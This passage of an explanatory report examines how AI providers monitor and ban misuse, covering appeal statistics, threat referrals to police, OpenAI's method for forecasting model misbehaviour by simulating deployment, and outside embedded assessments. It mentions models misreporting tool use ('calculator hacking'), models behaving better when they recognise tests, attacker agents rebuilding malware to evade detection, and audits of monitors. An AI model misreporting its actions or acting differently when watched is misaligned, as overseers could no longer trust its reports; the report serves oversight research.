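| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
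| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, to about 63,000 a day, and appeals rose by nearly the same factor. Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, which could mean that Anthropic's detectors became less accurate as they banned more accounts, or that its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

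These figures don't measure how often bans are mistaken. The 42,000 reversals come to 0.37% of bans, but many innocent people never appeal. If all bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million would be mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Reviewers could get a better estimate by re-examining a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

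Anthropic also does not break down its ban totals by reason, or separate the API from the chat app. The reasons it lists include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported locations. One person who opens 1,000 accounts with a script can add 1,000 to the count. The published figures also do not show how many customers Anthropic warned, how many requests it blocked, or how long an appeal takes.

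For an API customer, how long an appeal takes may matter more than its outcome. A person who loses a chat account can switch to another service the same day, but a company that loses its API account may have a product that stops working for thousands of end users, who did nothing wrong and cannot appeal. In its guidance on appeals, Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but gives no deadline. A provider can limit this damage by restricting only one key or feature while a person reviews the evidence, unless the suspected harm is too serious to wait for that review.

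### Telling other companies and the authorities

Anthropic shares some of its findings with governments, other companies and victims. It also publishes indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses, web domains and Telegram groups that an attacker used. Other providers can search their own records for these indicators.

Such indicators can go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. A list of the old files' fingerprints would then no longer help. Descriptions of behaviour should last longer. Anthropic contributed some of its findings about attackers' techniques to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches and is discussing with MITRE how MITRE's catalogue could cover attacks run by AI agents.

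Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a customer to a criminal group and passes on the customer's details, other providers may close that customer's accounts too. The customer would then have to appeal to each provider, perhaps without knowing which one first made the accusation.

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material, which leaves them less room for judgement. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. About 84% came from matching uploads against fingerprints of known material. A classifier for uncatalogued material led to another 2,018, and 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming.

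The law gives providers less guidance on what to do when a user writes about violence. In February 2026, police said, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. ChatGPT is a consumer product, and the case did not involve the API.

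O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

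By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention a target or a time, as Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* also reported. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today, and promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

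A looser threshold for referring accounts to the police would include more people who pose no threat, which is easy to overlook when judging an account whose owner is known to have killed people. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 50 accounts, including one of the five, while a looser rule might refer 1,000, including four. The looser rule would refer three more attackers, but it would also give the police details of 947 more people who posed no threat. Some of them might be in distress or writing fiction, and a visit from armed officers could do them real harm. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the number of accounts OpenAI refers or how many more it expects to refer under the new criteria.

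If similar messages had come through an API, the provider might not have known the user's name. It could have identified the customer and perhaps passed on a coded identifier for the user, but only the customer could have matched that identifier to a person. A threshold based on imminent danger would also have to allow for the time needed to reach someone at the customer who can look up the user.

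### Turning traffic into tests

Findings from real traffic can also help a developer test its next model before release. OpenAI already keeps sets of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and tries them on new ones. These sets show how a model copes with difficult prompts, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method for estimating that. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

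1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, then use it to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
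5. After release, run the same grading model on real traffic and compare.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tool use and producing sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least that factor. The method's forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with seven for forecasts based on the older sets of difficult prompts.

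For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They did beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to reduce.

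The simulated conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the conventional tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users.

The method is unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the method's practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and still uses deliberate attacks to look for anything rarer.

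The biggest gap for API customers is that the main study left out their traffic, along with business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The test therefore would not include automated scripts or unusual system prompts that appear only in API traffic.

A separate experiment shows how OpenAI might include agents. The researchers replayed 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used coding agents. Another language model simulated the tools' results, because rerunning the real tools could have changed live files. A detector did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones. But the simulating model had a copy of the code each employee was working on and a database of earlier tool results. A provider usually has no copy of an API customer's systems, so the customer's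 tools would be much harder to simulate.

Outsiders can use public chat logs to estimate how common a model's faults are, though less accurately than providers can with their own data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers this approach for researchers and governments without access to private traffic. When OpenAI used 100,000 WildChat conversations in place of its own data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one.

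### Who checks the monitors

Most of the evidence about how well providers monitor misuse comes from the providers themselves. Government institutes in the US and the UK test some of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic says the institutes' expertise in areas such as cybersecurity helps it resist sophisticated attackers. These tests can find weaknesses in the safeguards but are less suited to finding innocent customers whom the monitors wrongly flag.

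European law requires some reporting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the company's own detection and users' complaints, but only for certain features of the Claude chat app.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations would examine its work from inside the company. Their assignments mostly concern how OpenAI's models behave, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in a large training run. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.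 None of these assignments is an audit of how OpenAI detects misuse by customers.

The terms of Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI show what an outside audit of misuse monitoring might look like, and where it could fall short. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, with six people working for four months and a similar right to explain the assessment's limits.

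Critics wanted much more access for outside evaluators, to whom OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

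GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with companies' own use of AI agents and the alignment of their models, so even this more ambitious plan would not begin with customers' misuse.

Auditors could check misuse monitoring without reading much private text. They could open ordinary accounts, send requests that imitate known kinds of misuse, and count how many the provider catches. This would estimate recall for those kinds, but not for misuse that nobody has thought of. They could also review a random sample of bans with the evidence behind each one. This would be more informative than the number of successful appeals, and the auditors would need to see only the accounts in the sample.

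### Do bans stop misuse or move it?

People often try to come back after a provider bans them. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, and the Kenyan propagandist returned to OpenAI's platform. Misuse can also move to another model, as it did when Latitude's own models handled the AI Dungeon requests that OpenAI's filter caught. In each case, a count of closed accounts or blocked requests would have overstated how much misuse had stopped.

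Attackers can also prepare for a ban. Anthropic reports that one Russian-speaking criminal automatically switched to a victim's AI keys as soon as they were obtained in the attack. Others use PentAGI, a publicly available set of tools that lets AI agents carry out many steps of an attack. A ban removes their access to one model, but they keep the software and may be able to connect it to another.

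Banned users can get around a ban most completely by running an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no account to close. Nobody knows how many do this, since their requests no longer reach any provider. Investigators may be able to tell from an attacker's machine or malware which model the attacker used after losing access to Claude or ChatGPT.

Some evidence suggests that attackers don't regard all models as interchangeable. Criminals pay for stolen access to commercial models, even though they could run open-weight ones without an account. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Losing access to the best model could make a long, largely automated intrusion slower or less successful, but it would probably matter very little to someone writing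 phishing emails or political comments.

A provider that suspects someone will switch may therefore benefit from delaying a ban. While the account stays open, investigators can identify and warn targets and find linked accounts. But the person can also keep using the model, so waiting is hard to justify when the next request could contribute to serious harm.
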